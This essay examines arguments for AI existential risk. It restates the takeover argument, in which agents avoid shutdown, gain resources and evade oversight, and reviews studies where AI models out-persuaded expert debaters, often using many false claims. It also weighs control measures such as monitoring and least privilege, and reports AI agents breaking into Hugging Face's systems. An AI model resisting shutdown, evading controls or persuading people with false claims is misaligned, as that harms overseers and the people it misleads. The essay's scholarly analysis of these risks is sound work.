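A simple way to see whether an ambiguous word matters to an argument is to remove it. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critic of Bostrom, points out that the danger depends on a few specific tasks, not on "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom himself listed six: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include planning, speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion in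 their summary of the usual argument. Without the word "intelligence", the argument could go like this:

1. Developers may build AI agents that are better than the people and institutions overseeing them at planning, persuading, hacking, designing technology and earning money.
2. Some of these agents may have goals that nobody intended, because it is difficult to specify exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
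3. For most goals, an agent will do better if nobody switches it off or changes its goals, and if it has more resources.
4. Agents with these abilities could prevent people from stopping them, and could pursue their goals in ways that kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.

The argument needs only something close to dominance over a short list of tasks, which is much less than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. This version makes sense even if intelligence isn't one quantity, and it doesn't need a general factor or a scale from mice to machines. An agent might still be dangerous if it couldn't load a dishwasher, or remember where acorns are buried as well as a squirrel can.

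But the new version needs more evidence. If intelligence were a single quantity, a machine's success in mathematics would be a reason to expect it to persuade well too. Without that assumption, someone has to show that AI is good enough at each task on the list. Nobody knows what level is enough, or how many of the abilities an agent would need. Suppose there are four abilities, and AI has an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level in each. If disaster requires all four, the chance is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. If any one is enough, the chance is about 94 per cent. The real requirement is probably somewhere in between, since an agent that is poor at laboratory work could pay or persuade people to do it.

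The statement about unintended goals is uncertain too. Developers can test a system and correct it before giving it much power, but those tests are less useful if the system behaves differently when it has more freedom. Calling the system intelligent or unintelligent doesn't help settle this.

### Can AI persuade better than experts?

Researchers have measured one ability on the list, persuasion, against unusually strong human competition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations typically took 14 minutes.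 The table shows, in points on the 100-point scale, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| People persuading | Number of persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
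| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies by vote, had three weeks' notice, and averaged eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000, and all earned bonuses based on how they compared with the AI. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their own past conversations. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment, this coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' own improvement, about 1 point, was small enough to be due to chance.

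No individual beat the AI's average either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are cautious, because each debater had only about 18 conversations and the statistical method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

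In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased average donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, so saying that the AI raised about 15p more per person is safer than saying it was three times as good.

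These results come close to showing that AI is superhuman at one specific task, persuading strangers in short typed conversations. But champion debaters may not be the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators, politicians or someone the participant already trusted might do better. The canvassers, who are used to talking, had to type. The participants were paid, and outside a study many would have stopped reading.

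Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision that participants made about four and a half months later.

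The evidence supports only part of what the argument for existential risk requires. Temporarily changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than persuading an engineer to ignore an alarm. The AI models were also pursuing a goal the researchers had given them.

### Does the advantage come from supplying facts quickly?

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took around 95 seconds. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait as long before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a likely range of about 1.7 either way.

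Speed roughly accounts for the machine's lead, though even the slow version did as well as world-class debaters who had spent weeks preparing. The machine won with an advantage much closer to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

The speed probably helped by letting the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 with the limits. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, and the limits changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. But participants' ratings fit the explanation, because the limits lowered their ratings of how much they had learned by more than their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

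Earlier experiments with 76,977 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also support it. They tested eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories and appealing to people's moral values were less effective. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

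In those experiments, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the full-speed AI's 25 extra claims in 2026 should have put it 7.5 points ahead of the slow version, but it was only 4.2 points ahead. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that each new claim adds less once there are already many.

Many of the models' claims were false, so "fast retrieval" is a generous description of what they did. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive, so making things up didn't seem to be what persuaded people. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims overall. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost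 no relationship to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

Facts seem to help less with getting people to act than with changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In one experiment, the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition, who probably needed encouragement to sign more than reasons to agree.

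So we can't assume that the AI raised more for charity because it supplied more facts. It was told to use a particular kind of fact, about what a donation achieves, and nobody tested a slow version against the canvassers. There is fairly good evidence, though, that producing relevant information quickly does help to change people's opinions. Sorting and retrieving information, which some people say is all AI does, may therefore be one of the ways it could gain power.

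### Is power more important than intelligence?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that the debate about superintelligence should focus on how much power an AI system has to affect the world. Like Henrich, they think that human power comes from tools and knowledge, not raw intelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a rival species. They also think people can limit an AI system's power whatever its abilities are.

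A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to do this, including audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its job requires. For example, a program that checks expense claims needs to read receipts but not to transfer money. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.

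This is a strong objection to any argument that infers control of the world directly from ability. The best planner in history could do little from a locked room with no way to contact anyone. The objection is also a good reason to ask what a machine can access and who can switch it off, instead of making the vague claim that it would be "out of control".

But abilities can also be a way to get power. An agent that is good at hacking may gain access nobody gave it, and one that is good at persuasion may get permission. People may also give up power willingly. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a forum post, points to an interview in which Narayanan himself seemed to imagine company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI. A company head who always follows the machine's advice still has formal power, but would find it hard to notice bad advice.

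*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". That may be fair if superintelligence means a single quantity that automatically brings power. The objection doesn't apply when the argument is stated without the word "intelligence", as a claim that specific abilities would be enough to defeat the controls. The reply also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from AI's gradual effects to the conclusion that it is like earlier technologies. People could still lose control through a gradual change.

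Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Testing this could settle part of the dispute. The donation study is some evidence against the prediction, if giving away part of a £1 bonus counts as acting against one's interests. But most people who give to charity are glad they did, and the canvassers worked alone. A fairer test would need larger stakes, a request people would later regret granting, and a human team with its own software.

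Both sides could agree that systems well short of superintelligence need controls. Müller and Cannon make this point at the end of their paper, warning of serious damage from instrumental AI that people design or use badly. In July 2026, AI agents that were not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Would improvement slow down?

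Many warnings rely on Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that such improvement would probably bring diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. His best-known example is computer chips, where doubling the number of components on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

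Benthall makes a similar point using a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort/difficulty

If a machine works on improving itself, its effort grows as it becomes more able. Suppose its ability starts at 1, and each year it gains half its current ability divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If the difficulty stays at 1, its ability explodes, growing by half every year and reaching about 58 after ten years. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its ability, the machine still improves steadily, but it gains only 0.5 every year and reaches 6 after ten years.

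Benthall adds that a machine can't make itself much better at prediction by rewriting its own program. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, and its speed depends on its hardware. To improve further it needs better data, which it can get only by interacting with the world, much as Kelly's physicists need a collider. Benthall accepts that this argument isn't decisive, and it mostly doesn't apply if developers keep giving a program new hardware and data.

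The formula also needs a unit of intelligence, which neither Bostrom nor Benthall provides. Suppose that the longest task a machine can do takes a person 1 hour in the first year, then 2, 4 and 8 hours over the next three years. The same progress accelerates if measured in hours but is steady if measured in doublings, at one per year. The objection that intelligence brings diminishing returns therefore has no clear meaning without a stated measure of intelligence. Anyone who rejects a single scale of intelligence should be as careful with this objection as with the intelligence explosion itself.

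The question is clearer for a single ability, such as persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive, and they estimated that a hundred times as much would add about 3.2, which is a strongly diminishing return. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Developers can therefore find a more effective method even as the returns to another fall. Persuasion must have some limit, since nobody can agree with a policy by more than 100 points, but we don't know how close human persuaders already are to it.

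Diminishing returns also don't show that machines will stop near the human level. Chess engines usually gain less from each further doubling of their search, yet they are far ahead of every grandmaster. The speed at which machines pass the people overseeing them matters more to the argument about existential risk. If the dangerous abilities arrive over decades, people will have time to discover unintended goals in weaker systems and improve their controls, but if the abilities arrive within a few months, the controls will have to work the first time.
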